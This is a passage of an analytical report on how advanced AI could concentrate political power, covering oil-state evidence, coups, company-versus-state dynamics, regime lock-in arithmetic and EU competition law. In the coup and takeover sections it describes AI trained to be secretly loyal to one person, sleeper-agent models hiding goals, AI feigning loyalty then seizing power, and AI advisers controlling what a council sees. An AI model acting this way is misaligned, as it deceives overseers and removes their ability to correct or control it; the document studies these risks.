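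They think the comparison with rentier states is a mistake. The economist Hazem Beblawi, an early theorist of such states, meant states that live on money from abroad, collected with the help of only a small part of the population. He wrote that even a substantial rent from inside the country was not enough to make a state rentier. AI revenue would come largely from domestic companies, and the citizens who owned them could refuse to pay taxes or threaten to stop production, much as workers can strike today.

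This shows that AI revenue need not work like oil revenue, but how much protection it offers depends on who the owners are. A government that taxes wages needs millions of people to keep working, while one that taxes five AI companies needs the cooperation of five boards. If one of those companies shut down its data centres in protest, officials could seize the buildings and switch the machines back on, but they could not seize the skills of a striking workforce in the same way.

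Goldstein and Salib accept that ownership matters and criticise Kulveit and colleagues for saying little about it. They point out that taxation can spread ownership, because people who receive enough redistributed income can buy shares. Wide ownership would give more people an interest in protecting property and more money to fund an opposition. But a person with a few shares in an AI company cannot withhold its output, so shares would not fully replace the power to strike.

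Goldstein and Salib expect voters to remain in control even if one private company owned all the AI, because the majority could vote to expropriate the company or regulate it heavily. They consider this arrangement stable because the small minority of voters who would produce most of the wealth could not outvote the rest. But it would be stable only if the company obeyed the vote, and a company that also supplied the army's drones and the tax office's software would be well placed to refuse.

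Norway has enormous oil revenue and a government that still responds to its voters. It had universal suffrage for more than half a century before it found large amounts of oil in 1969, so it is good evidence that an established democracy can receive a fortune and remain democratic. It is weaker evidence about AI, because oil replaced some of Norway's taxes but none of its soldiers, judges or civil servants.

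### What oil has done to other countries

Oil-producing countries are often less democratic than others, but they differ in many ways besides oil. *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), by Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, therefore compared each country with itself over time, using records going back to 1800. It found no sign that oil and mineral wealth held democracy back.

Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and found that oil's effect on democracy had changed. Until the 1970s, a handful of Western companies kept most of the profit from oil in poorer countries. Governments then nationalised the industry or negotiated better terms. Between 1940 and 1980, dictatorships that produced at least $100 of oil per person a year democratised at almost the same rate as other dictatorships. After 1980, the other dictatorships democratised at more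 than twice the rate of these oil producers, and at five times the rate of those producing at least $500 per person. The political scientist Ranjit Lall later filled gaps in the data with statistical estimates and also found a harmful effect only after the nationalisations.

The timing suggests that oil entrenched dictators once they received the money themselves. For AI, it therefore matters whether the profits go to the state or stay with private companies, although very rich companies would bring dangers of their own.

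If oil money protects dictators, losing it should weaken them. Andersen, Hamang and Ross (2022) tested this in *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments*, using 36 countries whose production per person had peaked and then fallen for at least ten years. They tracked each country's democracy score, which ran from 0 to 100% and was based on ratings of its elections and political freedoms, from ten years before the peak to twenty years after. Before the peak, scores moved in line with the group average. Ten years after it, 33 of the 36 countries had become more democratic. After fifteen years, scores had risen by about 9 percentage points relative to the trend, and by about 13 points in countries whose production peaked after 1980.

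Other changes fit the explanation. Ten years after the peak, government revenue had fallen by about 10% of national income, though data were available for only 27 countries. Protests for democracy became more common and elections more competitive. Some other event could explain these changes only if it coincided with the peaks in many countries at different dates. Even after these gains, the former boom countries remained much less democratic than countries without oil.

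Bueno de Mesquita and Smith studied data on 108 countries from 1972 to 1994, measuring freedoms and sources of information that help people organise, such as civil liberties and access to radio. When governments with the smallest coalitions faced rising unrest, extra oil revenue or foreign aid worth 10% of national income reduced these freedoms over the next five years by about a fifth of a standard deviation, a modest amount. It had no significant effect among governments with the largest coalitions. The measures of unrest and coalition size were crude, but the pattern was similar when they used a standard index of democracy instead.

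This fits Norway and suggests AI revenue would be most dangerous in countries that are already dictatorships. Established democracies are safer, though not immune. Venezuela held competitive elections for four decades after 1958 and later lost them while still dependent on oil revenue.

AI could have a larger effect than oil, because even the richest oil state has needed people to guard its palaces and run its ministries. The effect might also last longer. The 36 countries became more democratic as their oil fields ran dry, but revenue from AI could keep growing.

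### Who enforces an election result

In February 1986, President Ferdinand Marcos of the Philippines claimed victory in an election that independent observers believed he had lost to Corazon Aquino. About thirty computer operators walked out of the official count because the published figures did not match their own. Within two weeks, the defence minister and a senior general had rebelled. Huge crowds blocked the tanks sent to arrest the two men, and the soldiers refused to fire. Marcos fled the country on February 25.

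The votes removed Marcos only because people he depended on acted on them. If software had counted the ballots and drones had cleared the streets, he would have needed the loyalty of only the few people who controlled the machines. As in Przeworski's coin-toss model, a selfish winner has no reason to hold another election if the losers cannot fight.

Leaders face restraints other than soldiers. Many politicians believe in elections, and one who cancelled them might lose allies, trade or the respect of his own family. These restraints could preserve a democracy long after its citizens had lost the power to resist. But they would have to restrain every future leader, and a leader who ignored them would have less to fear than Marcos did.

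Goldstein and Salib doubt that citizens would become powerless. Technology that helps a state detect a rebellion could also help people threaten the state, and they cite Bostrom's suggestion that very destructive weapons may become cheap enough for ordinary people to obtain. Leaders might then have more to fear from their citizens than they do today.

In Acemoglu's model, however, such weapons would raise both a revolt's chance of success and the share of the economy it destroyed. Suppose the elite takes half of income, and an engineered virus would make victory certain but destroy 90% of the economy. Using it would leave the citizens with 10% of the original income instead of 50%, so the elite might not believe they would use it. A fanatic might use it anyway, but governments would respond to that danger with more surveillance. Weapons that could disable a drone or protect a crowd would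 help citizens more, because using them would destroy much less.

*Position* urges governments to introduce a tax on tokens, the units of text that AI models process, before they lose their incentive to look after citizens. Voters are in a stronger position to demand such a tax while the economy still depends on them. But a later government that no longer needed its voters could repeal the tax and take the money back, as the elite in Acemoglu's model does once the danger of revolt has passed.

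## How an AI advantage could be turned into control

Someone with far better AI than anyone else would still have to make other people obey. Other people would at first run the armies, courts and tax offices, and many of them would resist a takeover. As 80,000 Hours points out, no single institution makes all the world's important decisions today. No country earns more than about a quarter of the world's income, and no company earns even 1%. An elected leader, the head of an AI company, the two together or a whole state might try to gain control, and each would face different opponents.

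### What AI would change about coups

Coup plotters rarely defeat the whole army. A few battalions may be enough if the other units stay in their barracks. But even those battalions contain hundreds of people who could refuse an order or warn the government. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes three ways advanced AI could remove that obstacle.

Developers could make AI systems loyal to a single person. In one of Forethought's examples, a country buys robot soldiers during a crisis with a rival power, and the head of state insists that they obey him as commander-in-chief. Everyone is in a hurry, and the developers train the robots to follow both the law and his orders without settling which takes priority if they conflict. Nobody has planned a coup, yet the robots might carry out an illegal order that human soldiers would have refused.

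The loyalty could also be secret. A company head who had replaced his engineers with obedient AI could tell it to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation could pass the loyalty on to its successors, and one of them might later control weapons for an army that had tested it and found nothing wrong. Researchers have already built experimental "sleeper agents", models that hide a goal until they can act on it. Such a goal would be hardest for inspectors to find if the company's AI were much better than their own.

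A few people might have exclusive access to AI that surpasses the best human experts at strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons design. Forethought estimates that by 2030 a company could afford to run millions or even billions of copies of such an AI, if it were as efficient as the human brain. A president or executive who kept these copies to himself would have better advice than the officials whose job was to restrain him. He could use them to find weak points in the constitution, or to make other AI systems secretly loyal to him.

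All of this requires AI far more capable than today's. Loyal and secretly loyal systems also become dangerous only when governments and armies rely on them, so a country that kept people in its police and army would be at less risk. Forethought also allows for the possibility that the AI is only pretending to be loyal, in which case a plotter could take power with its help and then lose that power to it.

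### An elected leader who entrenches himself

An elected head of government already commands the army, appoints senior officials and influences what the state buys, so he could gain much of the control he wants through steps that look lawful. In a scenario from Forethought, a popular president installs AI throughout the executive branch and orders it to put his directives first, with only minimal legal checks. Newspapers object and officials resign, but AI does the work of those who leave, and the courts allow the change.

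In *These Parchment Barriers*, an essay for a new OpenAI blog, Dean Ball recalls David Hume's remark that rulers have nothing to support them but opinion. Ball fears that AI will let rulers rule without that support. He and his team at OpenAI consider such concentration of power the most serious long-run risk from AI.

Anyone trying to turn an AI advantage into control would need other people's cooperation until machines could replace them. According to 80,000 Hours, democracies seldom slide all the way into dictatorship, and mature democracies almost never have coups. Those governments needed thousands of willing people, so their record is a poor guide to a government that machines already run. It is more relevant to the years of transition, when judges, legislators and generals could still refuse to let a leader automate their institutions.

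Suppliers could also refuse, as Anthropic did in 2026 when it would not let the US Department of Defense use its models to power fully autonomous weapons. Gautam Mukunda, in a July column for Bloomberg, described the two sides as at war over this, even though American forces had reportedly used Anthropic's systems in capturing the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro.

The dispute showed that a company may turn down a powerful customer on principle. It is less clear whether a refusal can stop a government. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) mentions that the Pentagon had also given contracts to Google, OpenAI and xAI, so it could turn to them instead. One company's refusal would be decisive only if its AI were far ahead of the rest, and the government would then depend on a supplier run by unelected executives.

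### A company that outgrows its government

*Could a company overpower nations?* (Cotra, 2026) explains how a company might turn an AI advantage into control. Governments will increasingly need AI to protect people from AI, just as police need cars to catch criminals who have cars. Cotra expects every army to depend on AI eventually. As long as several companies have similar models, a government can use one company's AI to guard against another's.

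An intelligence explosion could turn a lead of a few months into an enormous gap in capability. Other AIs might then no longer be good enough to check the leader's. Cotra writes that if the leader were Anthropic, we might have to rely on its model Claude "to protect ourselves from Claude".

The company could sell its AI to the government but train it to obey the company's own chief executive. The government would then be like one whose staff all worked for a foreign power. Or the company could keep its best AI in-house and use it to develop weapons that threatened the US military. Cotra suggests requiring companies to sell any model they use internally and to train their models to obey the law rather than the company. Outsiders would check that they complied.

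A company attempting any of this would first have to overcome its own government, which has an army and can shut down a data centre. The directive that kept Fable 5 from the public in June 2026 showed that the state could still give orders to a leading developer. But a ban on release does not stop a company from using a model for its own research, which is how Cotra thinks a lead would grow. To act in time, officials would need to know what a company's unreleased models can do, which few outsiders now know.

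Mukunda cites the East India Company as a precedent for a company with the powers of a state. It won the right to tax Bengal in 1765 and raised taxes during a famine that killed at least a million people. Its army grew to about 260,000 soldiers, roughly twice the size of Britain's. In the 1770s, almost a quarter of MPs held shares in the company or took its money. Britain nationalised the company after the Indian rebellion of 1857 and took over its land and army.

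The British state eventually prevailed over the East India Company, but more than ninety years after the company began taxing Bengal. The company's soldiers were in India and posed no threat to London. A government trying to restrain an AI company might be in a weaker position, because the company's systems could be running the government's own offices.

AI companies have begun to spend heavily on politics as well. Mukunda reports that AI billionaires spent more than $29 million on one Democratic primary in New York. They backed different candidates, though, so their money partly cancelled out. This spending would be more worrying if one company could outspend all the others or if the companies agreed on what they wanted.

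Very few people control these companies. Anthropic's seven founders hold 50.1% of the votes even after its stock market listing, according to Newsbomb's *Ντάριο Αμοντέι*, a Greek news report, so outside shareholders cannot overrule them. The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* reports that Altman briefed OpenAI staff on how the race to superintelligence might end. In one ending, a company with self-improving AI uses it to "melt everyone else's GPUs", the chips its rivals run on. Altman reportedly called this terrible, but also said that OpenAI must not fall behind.

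### A government and a company together

A leader who wants loyal AI and a company that fears its government could each remove the other's main obstacle. Replying to Cotra, a reader called Linch argued that partial or full nationalisation was much more likely than a company overpowering the state. Under nationalisation, the executive branch would decide what values the AI had and who could use it. This would prevent the company from overpowering the state, but it could give one president both loyal AI and exclusive access to it.

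80,000 Hours describes a slower version in an invented scenario. After a breakthrough in 2029, the US government puts all AI development under a secret council of officials and executives. The leading company gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's AI advisers. When the president proposes to block a merger that would strengthen the company, the AI advisers predict economic collapse and a Chinese victory, and the proposal fails. By 2035 the executives could take control of the council, but they don't need to, because the other members see only what the company's systems show them.

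The scenario depends on nobody being able to get a good second opinion. Ordinary citizens ask their own AI advisers about the merger, but the two merging companies made most of those advisers too. A president with access to an independent model of similar quality could have checked the forecast.

The partners would also have reason to distrust each other. Forethought notes that a new ruler could replace even his closest allies with AI. A company head who helped make a president impossible to remove would then depend on the president's goodwill, and the president could never be sure whom the company's AI served. Neither could make the other a believable promise, just as the elite in Acemoglu's model could not promise to keep sharing its income.

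People have often entered such bargains anyway. In November 1799 the politician Emmanuel Sieyès recruited Napoleon for a coup, expecting to direct the new government, but Napoleon pushed him aside within weeks. Distrust may prevent some alliances, but it will not stop a partner who overestimates his own position.

Some company leaders are wary of giving their technology to a single government. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* quotes a September 2026 CBS interview in which Amodei said that one government could abuse AI as easily as one company could. He preferred some kind of joint oversight by several democracies, which he thought would take years to arrange.

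### One state over all the others

A group that controlled one country would still face the rest of the world. Some forecasters think the first country with superintelligence, AI far better than people at nearly everything, could overpower all the others. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* calls this view the dominance doctrine. Its supporters expect the leading country to develop weapons and defences that nobody else can match, then use threats or attacks to shut down all other AI programmes. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that armies without superintelligence would be "hopelessly outclassed" within years.

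Such a country would have Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that being first would be enough to gain it. In their example, a country with AI at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but have little advantage over one at level 29. Weapons also take time to manufacture, so a brilliant drone design can't win a war until factories have built many drones.

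Rivals could also steal the leader's models. On a five-level scale of computer security, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put AI companies at about level 2 or 3, while stopping the most capable states would require level 5. AI may help companies close that gap by finding and repairing their security flaws, but it will also help the thieves.

An intelligence explosion might take the leader from level 15 to level 30 before anyone could follow or steal the result. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that such rapid progress would make people more likely to lose control of the AI, in which case no country would have the advantage. This gives countries a reason not to race, but little reason to hope that power will stay contestable.

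Nuclear weapons are a harder obstacle. Patell and Guest point out that the leader would have to reduce the expected damage from retaliation to a level it could bear. Suppose a rival has 300 warheads, and the leader has a 99% chance of destroying or intercepting each one. On average, three would still get through. If the chances are independent, the chance of stopping all 300 is 0.99^300, or about 5%. To have a 90% chance of stopping them all, the leader would need about a 99.96% chance of stopping each one. The chances might not be independent, because a single attack on the rival's command system could disable the whole arsenal at once. But the leader could not test such an attack in advance, and if it failed, the whole arsenal might remain usable.

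Missile interceptors in orbit might be able to break nuclear deterrence. In a November 2026 podcast from Forethought, Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson discussed this possibility and how SpaceX's Starship rocket could give the United States about 99% of the world's launch capacity. Parrack expects the United States to build the capability but hold back from using it. Rivals could respond by jamming or hacking the satellites, firing lasers at them from the ground or attacking launch sites.

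A rival might not wait to find out whether it could still retaliate. Patell and Guest warn that a country could start a war because it believed the United States was about to gain a decisive advantage, even if no such advantage was possible. Suppose war would be 30% as bad for the rival as losing its independence, and would certainly stop the American programme. The rival would then be better off fighting if it thought it otherwise had more than a 30% chance of being subjugated. If war had only an even chance of stopping the programme, the threshold would be 60%.

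The United States could try to lower the rival's estimate by promising restraint. The promise would not have to be fully convincing. In the example, lowering the estimate from 40% to 20% would prevent an attack that was certain to succeed. But Patell and Guest see two reasons for rivals to doubt such a promise. A penalty for breaking it that looks severe today, such as a damaged reputation or a large sum of money, may mean little to a country with overwhelming power. And a sincere president may have an aggressive successor, or become aggressive once domination is within reach.

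Dan Hendrycks and colleagues have proposed that states deter one another by threatening to sabotage any project that comes close to superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this might work, but only for a while. Better algorithms and chips would eventually let a country reach the same level without a huge data centre for rivals to find. If projects also became very secure against hacking, the only remaining threat would be missiles, and a government that wrongly suspected a secret project might fire them.

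### The American nuclear monopoly

From August 1945 to August 1949, only the United States had atomic bombs, which seemed to be a decisive weapon. Yet in those years the Soviet Union tightened its hold on eastern Europe, supported a communist takeover in Czechoslovakia and blockaded West Berlin. President Harry Truman responded to the blockade with an airlift.

The American atomic monopoly was weaker than it looked. The United States had about nine bombs in mid-1946 and fifty in mid-1948, and a team of dozens needed about two days to assemble one. In May 1949, a committee of American officers concluded that the planned atomic attack on Soviet cities would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender. The Soviet army could meanwhile have overrun much of western Europe. The monopoly also ended sooner than American officials expected. In July 1949, the Central Intelligence Agency considered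 mid-1953 the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb, but the Soviet Union tested one the following month.

In *Is an AI-pocalypse inevitable?*, the economist Kaushik Basu observes that atomic bombs have been used in war only while one country had a monopoly on them, and that restraint took hold only after others had them. But the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki at the end of a war that was already under way, and then went four years without using the bomb again, although no other country could have retaliated with one. Still, Basu is right that a monopoly removes one strong reason for restraint.

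The American monopoly on the atomic bomb is good evidence that a country can be the only one with a powerful weapon and still be unable or unwilling to rule the world with it. It is weaker evidence about AI. An atomic bomb could not design a better bomb or build a factory, so the American lead did not compound. After four years of self-improving AI, a country might have far more than the equivalent of fifty bombs. A future leader with obedient machines might also not need the airmen, allies and voters whose support Truman needed.

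### How likely is control by a very small group?

In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, an essay for Forethought's newsletter, nonplus (2026) estimates a chance of about 23% that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future. The estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI reliably does what the people controlling it intend. If there is a 50% chance that both conditions hold, those cases add only about 11.5 percentage points to the overall probability of this outcome.

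To reach the total, nonplus estimated the probability of each route separately, using a mixture of gut feeling and a simple model. The result is still subjective, because the model's inputs are more detailed gut feelings. Breaking a question into parts can expose a careless guess, but small errors multiply. For example, if a takeover required five steps, each with a 70% chance of success given the ones before, it would have a 17% chance of succeeding. If each step had an 80% chance, the takeover would have a 33% chance, and nobody can tell 70% from 80% for events like these. The essay gives wide ranges for this reason, and its 23% estimate is best read as one informed person's view that the danger is substantial.

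The ranking of the routes is more useful because others can examine the reasons behind it. Routes that include a head of government make up most of the 23%. Nonplus gives the highest odds to two of them: a dictatorship could pull ahead of democratic countries in AI, or an elected leader could team up with one of the top AI companies. Routes through company leaders add up to only about 8%, mainly because a company's own government can see it becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it.

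That reasoning is weakest in the situation Cotra fears, where a company gains an enormous lead within months and keeps its best models to itself. Readers who expect a fast and secret intelligence explosion should therefore put the risk from companies higher than 8%, or lower if they expect slow progress in public view. The autocratic route depends more on relations between states, because a dictator has already silenced most of his opponents at home. If his country pulled far enough ahead in AI, other governments would be the main check on him.

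## Whether control could be made permanent

Past rulers who seized power all eventually lost it, if only by dying. Whether AI could make control permanent depends on how likely a regime is to fall each year and whether that likelihood could keep shrinking.

### Putting "forever" into numbers

If an incumbent has the same chance p of losing power every year, its chance of keeping power for n years is (1 − p)^n. The half-life, the time by which half of such incumbents have lost power, is ln 0.5 / ln(1 − p) years.

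| Yearly chance of losing power | Half-life | Chance of lasting a century |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13.5 years | 0.6% |
| 1% | 69 years | 37% |
| 0.1% | 693 years | 90% |
| 0.01% | 6,931 years | 99% |

Even a regime with only a 0.01% chance of falling each year is almost certain to fall within 100,000 years. If the yearly chance never drops below some fixed value p above zero, every regime ends eventually, because the chance of surviving n years is at most (1 − p)^n, which shrinks towards zero as n grows.

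A constant yearly chance of losing power describes the past fairly well. *Here today, gone tomorrow*, by Haywood, Khmaladze and Brownrigg, found that the reigns of Chinese emperors from 221 BC to 1911 had a half-life of ten years, which means a reign had about a 6.7% chance of ending each year. An emperor who had ruled for thirty years was no more likely to lose the throne in the next year than one who had ruled for three. Arbesman's *The Life-Spans of Empires* (2011) found that an empire's risk of collapse did not depend on its age either. Discover's *The fall of empires as an exponential distribution* reports that the 41 empires he studied lasted 220 years on average, which corresponds to a yearly risk of about 0.45%. *The mortality of companies* cites research that found roughly the same pattern among Italian, Spanish and French firms.

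Marten Scheffer and colleagues found a slightly different pattern in *The vulnerability of aging states*, where the risk of a premodern state ending rose over its first 200 years or so and then levelled off. The risk does not fall towards zero with age in any of these records, so a permanent regime would need something that earlier ones lacked.

Permanent control would not require the same person to stay in charge, since a form of government or a set of values could outlast any one ruler, as the office of Chinese emperor did.

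### How AI could remove the causes of failure

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued that AI could lead to societies that stay stable for billions of years. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, he admitted that his case for this was "pretty hand-wavy" and had no detailed technical report behind it. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman made a fuller case in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), concluding that an institution run by AGI could pursue almost any fixed set of goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions, if no rival could threaten it.

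In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher Will MacAskill describes how a dominant power might use AGI to preserve a constitution. The power would train an AGI to understand the constitution and give it the goal of enforcing it. Every military and police machine would obey the constitution and consult the AGI when the text is unclear. The power would store copies of the AGI in several places and periodically reload the original to check that the working versions, which learn and change, still have the same goals. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to say what the US Constitution means.

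Exactly copying an AGI would stop a regime's purpose from drifting. People have preserved scriptures and constitutions for centuries, but each generation reads them differently. An AGI could preserve the interpretation along with the words. The AGI would also be hard to destroy. If copies at five sites each had an independent 1% chance of destruction in a year, and the regime always replaced lost copies, the chance of losing all five in one year would be one in ten billion. The calculation fails if a single event, such as a faulty update, can affect every site.

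Loyal machines would remove the danger of mutiny. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, add that a regime could make this loyalty last by saving a perfectly loyal model and regularly replacing its AI workforce with fresh copies. Lie detection could also help it find dissenters, though there might be none if a government could choose the preferences of the next generation. MacAskill thinks the subjects of a dictatorship after AGI would probably approve of their ruler, because they would have been designed to.

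General Francisco Franco ruled Spain for 36 years and chose Prince Juan Carlos to succeed him, expecting the prince to preserve the regime. Franco died in November 1975, and by the end of 1978 Spain had a democratic constitution. Medicine that stopped ageing would remove this problem of succession, because it could keep a single ruler in place for centuries. It would also give him more reason to hold on to power. MacAskill imagines Stalin avoiding the problem another way, by uploading his mind in the 1950s and filling the Soviet leadership, army and police with copies of himself.

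A regime can fall from within even if it has no outside rival to conquer it or arm rebels against it. Qin had no rivals left in China when its First Emperor died in 210 BC. By the traditional account, two officials then suppressed his choice of heir and put a weaker son on the throne. Rebellions followed, and the dynasty had fallen by 206 BC.

A regime would therefore need several of these mechanisms at once. For example, a ruler might have a 5% chance of losing power each year, made up of 3 percentage points from death or illness, 1 from mutiny and revolt, 0.8 from foreign enemies and 0.2 from everything else. If he stopped ageing and could cure every illness, his half-life in power would rise from 13.5 years to 34. If loyal machines also removed the risk of mutiny and revolt, it would rise to 69 years. Without foreign enemies, it would reach about 350 years, limited only by the remaining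 0.2% risk.

### What could still bring such a regime down

The people at the top could turn against each other. If the machines obey a committee of nine, five members might order them to arrest the other four. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that AI could make promises between rivals binding, for instance if both sides built their automated armies to obey the same treaty. Such a treaty could stay in force even if both sides came to regret it. But as Przeworski pointed out, no contract covers every eventuality, so the rivals would have to accept the AI's rulings on cases they had not foreseen.

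A sole ruler might change his mind. Finnveden and colleagues define lock-in as a large fall in uncertainty about how things will turn out, so they would still call his rule locked in if he could step down but almost certainly would not. Over thousands of years, though, even a small yearly chance that he changes his mind adds up. MacAskill thinks people may eventually be able to alter their own minds so that certain beliefs can never change, and a ruler might use this to guard against future doubts.

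Unforeseen events have also ended many regimes. Tim Kohler, an archaeologist who worked on the study of premodern states, says in Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* that droughts and catastrophes are often only triggers, and that their effect depends on what is happening inside a society. A regime with excellent forecasts and obedient machines might survive shocks that destroyed earlier ones. MacAskill also expects fewer surprises from new technology once a civilisation has discovered almost everything it can. But before then, the regime would have to survive a period of very rapid invention, and if it had silenced its critics, it might not learn of a mistake until too late.

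Errors in the original AGI would be hard to detect. If it misunderstands a clause of the constitution, every copy will misunderstand it in the same way, so comparing a copy with the original would not reveal the error.

*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) predicts that autonomous AI will make authoritarian states less secure. AI agents can cross borders, and no secret police can threaten them into confessing or obeying. Automation would also leave these states with more unemployed and disaffected citizens. This is a serious obstacle for a dictator if nobody learns how to make AI reliably loyal. But his subjects have less reason for hope than this suggests, because AI that escaped his control might keep power for itself.

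### From ten years to forever

A regime would not have to solve all these problems at once. MacAskill describes what he calls "lock-in escape velocity", in which leaders secure their power for ten years, use that time to secure the next twenty, and use those twenty to secure the next forty.

Whether this makes them permanent depends on how the risk changes from one stage to the next. If each stage has a 5% chance of failure, the regime has about a 60% chance of completing ten stages, which would take 10,230 years. It would still fall eventually, because every later stage carries the same 5% risk. If the chance of failure instead halved at every stage, from 5% to 2.5% and so on, the regime would have about a 90% chance of never falling. Someone born in the regime's second century would notice no difference between the two cases.

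Uncertainty about a regime's yearly risk of losing power also makes very long rule more likely than the average risk suggests. Suppose there is a 50% chance that lock-in works perfectly and a 50% chance that it leaves a 2% risk each year. The average yearly risk is 1%, and a regime with a steady 1% risk has about one chance in 23,000 of lasting a thousand years. This regime has a 50% chance, because lock-in may have removed the risk entirely. *Survivorship curves and existential risk*, a post about threats to humanity, similarly warns that simple survival curves can mislead when the risks at different times are correlated.

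### The dispute over a dominant institution

Goldstein and Salib object that *AGI and Lock-In* assumes the hardest step in its argument, the existence of a "dominant institution" with uncontested military and economic power. They point out that no such institution has ever existed. Even Rome at its height had a strong rival in Parthia. They therefore think the main question is how one could arise, especially among countries whose elections, divided powers and individual rights help to prevent it.

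Finnveden and colleagues suggest that most of the world's economic and military powers might agree to create a lasting institution and give it the means to defend itself. *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), an essay on the blog Crooked Timber, had already identified such an agreement as a key premise. Goldstein and Salib see no reason why groups with different values would agree to this, since each would give up its chance of winning later. Groups that want to bind themselves can already use contracts and legislation, which they can make as strong or long-lasting as they like.

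MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that governments might accept a stronger world authority to stop a dangerous race between countries or to manage an explosion of new technology. They might intend it as an emergency measure and later find that they could not undo it.

A dominant institution could also arise without anyone's consent. Disloyal soldiers and slow growth held back past empires. AI could remove both limits, so the lack of a world-dominating institution so far may be weak evidence of what could happen after an intelligence explosion. MacAskill expects that one country or alliance would then become far more powerful than all the others, even if no very small group took control.

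This is a good answer to the argument from history, but it only shows that dominance might become possible. The chance of permanent control by a dominant power is the chance that one arises multiplied by the chance that it then lasts. If these were 5% and 80%, the result would be 4%. The lock-in mechanisms mostly affect the second number. Goldstein and Salib mostly dispute the first, which depends on very uncertain questions, such as whether a lead in AI compounds and whether nuclear weapons would still deter the leader.

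Rulers might also become permanent without anyone dominating the world. If defence became much easier than attack, each country's regime could entrench itself and no outsider could overthrow it. MacAskill thinks this could last indefinitely in space, where the distances between stars might let each group keep whatever it first claimed. People would then have no way to remove their own rulers, even though states still balanced one another's power.

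Goldstein and Salib add that permanent values might do less harm than people fear, because markets can give people what they want even when participants are selfish. They make this argument only for markets under democratic government, so it does not apply to permanent rulers. They think democracy's ability to correct mistakes would become more valuable if dictators could live much longer.

### How long could an open order last?

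The same arithmetic applies to a political order whose rulers can be removed. If there is a 1% risk each year that someone takes power and can never be removed, the order has a 37% chance of lasting a century. Ordinary setbacks matter less, because a democracy that falls to a weak dictator can recover. But if the yearly risk of irreversible capture stays above some fixed level greater than zero, capture will eventually happen, even if voters have removed many bad governments before then.

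If the risks in successive years are p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on, the chance of lasting forever is

(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)…

As long as capture is not certain in any single year, this product is above zero only if the sum p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + … is finite. The risk must therefore approach zero fast enough to keep the sum finite. The table compares three orders that all start with a 1% risk.

| Yearly risk of capture | Chance of lasting 100 years | 1,000 years | Forever |
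|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 1% | 37% | 0.004% | 0 |
| Falls slowly: 1/100, 1/101, 1/102, … | 50% | 9% | 0 |
| Falls by a fiftieth each year | 65% | 61% | 61% |

In the middle case, the yearly risk falls to about 0.1% after 900 years, but the sum of the yearly risks still grows without limit. In the bottom case, the sum reaches only 0.5, and half of that comes in the first 34 years, so protecting the order early would do far more good than protecting it equally well a few centuries later.

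Slowing technology down would not necessarily reduce the total risk. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) study a similar total for technologies that could destroy civilisation, and find that if a risky technology already exists, further progress can make people safer by bringing protective technology sooner and by making society rich enough to spend more on safety. At a yearly risk of 1%, the chance of disaster is 39% over fifty years and about 5% over five.

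This argument applies only partly to political capture. Faster progress might shorten a dangerous period in which governments have excellent AI for surveillance and citizens have little protection against it. But it could also increase the risk by widening the leading developer's advantage. AI systems that protected the constitution might reduce the yearly risk much further, though people would need a way to replace any system that went wrong.

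## Keeping rivals able to catch up: access, competition and ownership

Nobody can make control permanent while rivals are close enough to catch up. Governments can help rivals by limiting how leading companies use their customers and data, stopping leading companies from buying competitors, giving rivals computing power, widening access to AI models, or spreading the ownership of AI companies. Each policy weakens a different advantage, so a leader that loses one may be able to rely on the others.

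### The Digital Markets Act

The European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2022) is the main law whose stated aim is contestable markets. Its preamble defines contestability as the ability of firms to overcome barriers to entry and expansion and challenge a dominant platform on the merits of their products.

The Act applies to "gatekeepers". A company is a gatekeeper if it has a significant impact on the EU market, runs an important gateway between businesses and their customers, and holds an entrenched and durable position or soon will. The European Commission, the EU's executive, presumes all this if the company meets three thresholds:

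- It has had EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three years, or was worth at least €75 billion in the last one, and offers the same service in at least three member states.
- The service has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU.
- It has had that many users in each of the last three years.

A company can dispute the presumption. The Commission can also designate a company below the thresholds after investigating factors such as its data and how hard it is for customers to leave. The list of services that count includes search engines, operating systems, virtual assistants and cloud computing, but not AI models.

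Gatekeepers have six months to comply. They must let people remove most of the gatekeepers' own apps, and may not rank their own products above similar ones from rivals. They must let other companies' software use the same phone features as their own, free of charge. They must also sell anonymised data about what people search for and click on to rival search engines on fair terms.

A search engine with more users collects more data on which results are useful, which improves it and attracts more users. Sharing that data weakens this compounding advantage by letting rivals learn from the leader's users too. Most of the other duties make it easier for customers to switch. None of them lowers the cost of training a leading AI model, so they do more to help a company with a good model find customers than to help a newcomer build one.

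The preamble also warns that a platform's lead can become unassailable, and it lets the Commission act before a market "tips irreversibly". This fits Sytsma's finding that early action works best. But the Commission may impose only the duties needed to keep such a market contestable.

### How far the Act has reached into AI

The Commission has applied the Act mostly to companies that could use an older monopoly to win in AI. In July 2026 it ordered Google to open its Android phone system to rival AI assistants, according to Cyprus Mail's *European Commission imposes new binding rules on Google* (2026). From July 2027, Android users will be able to wake another company's assistant by voice and have it book a taxi. From January 2027, Google must share search data with competitors, including chatbots that search the web.

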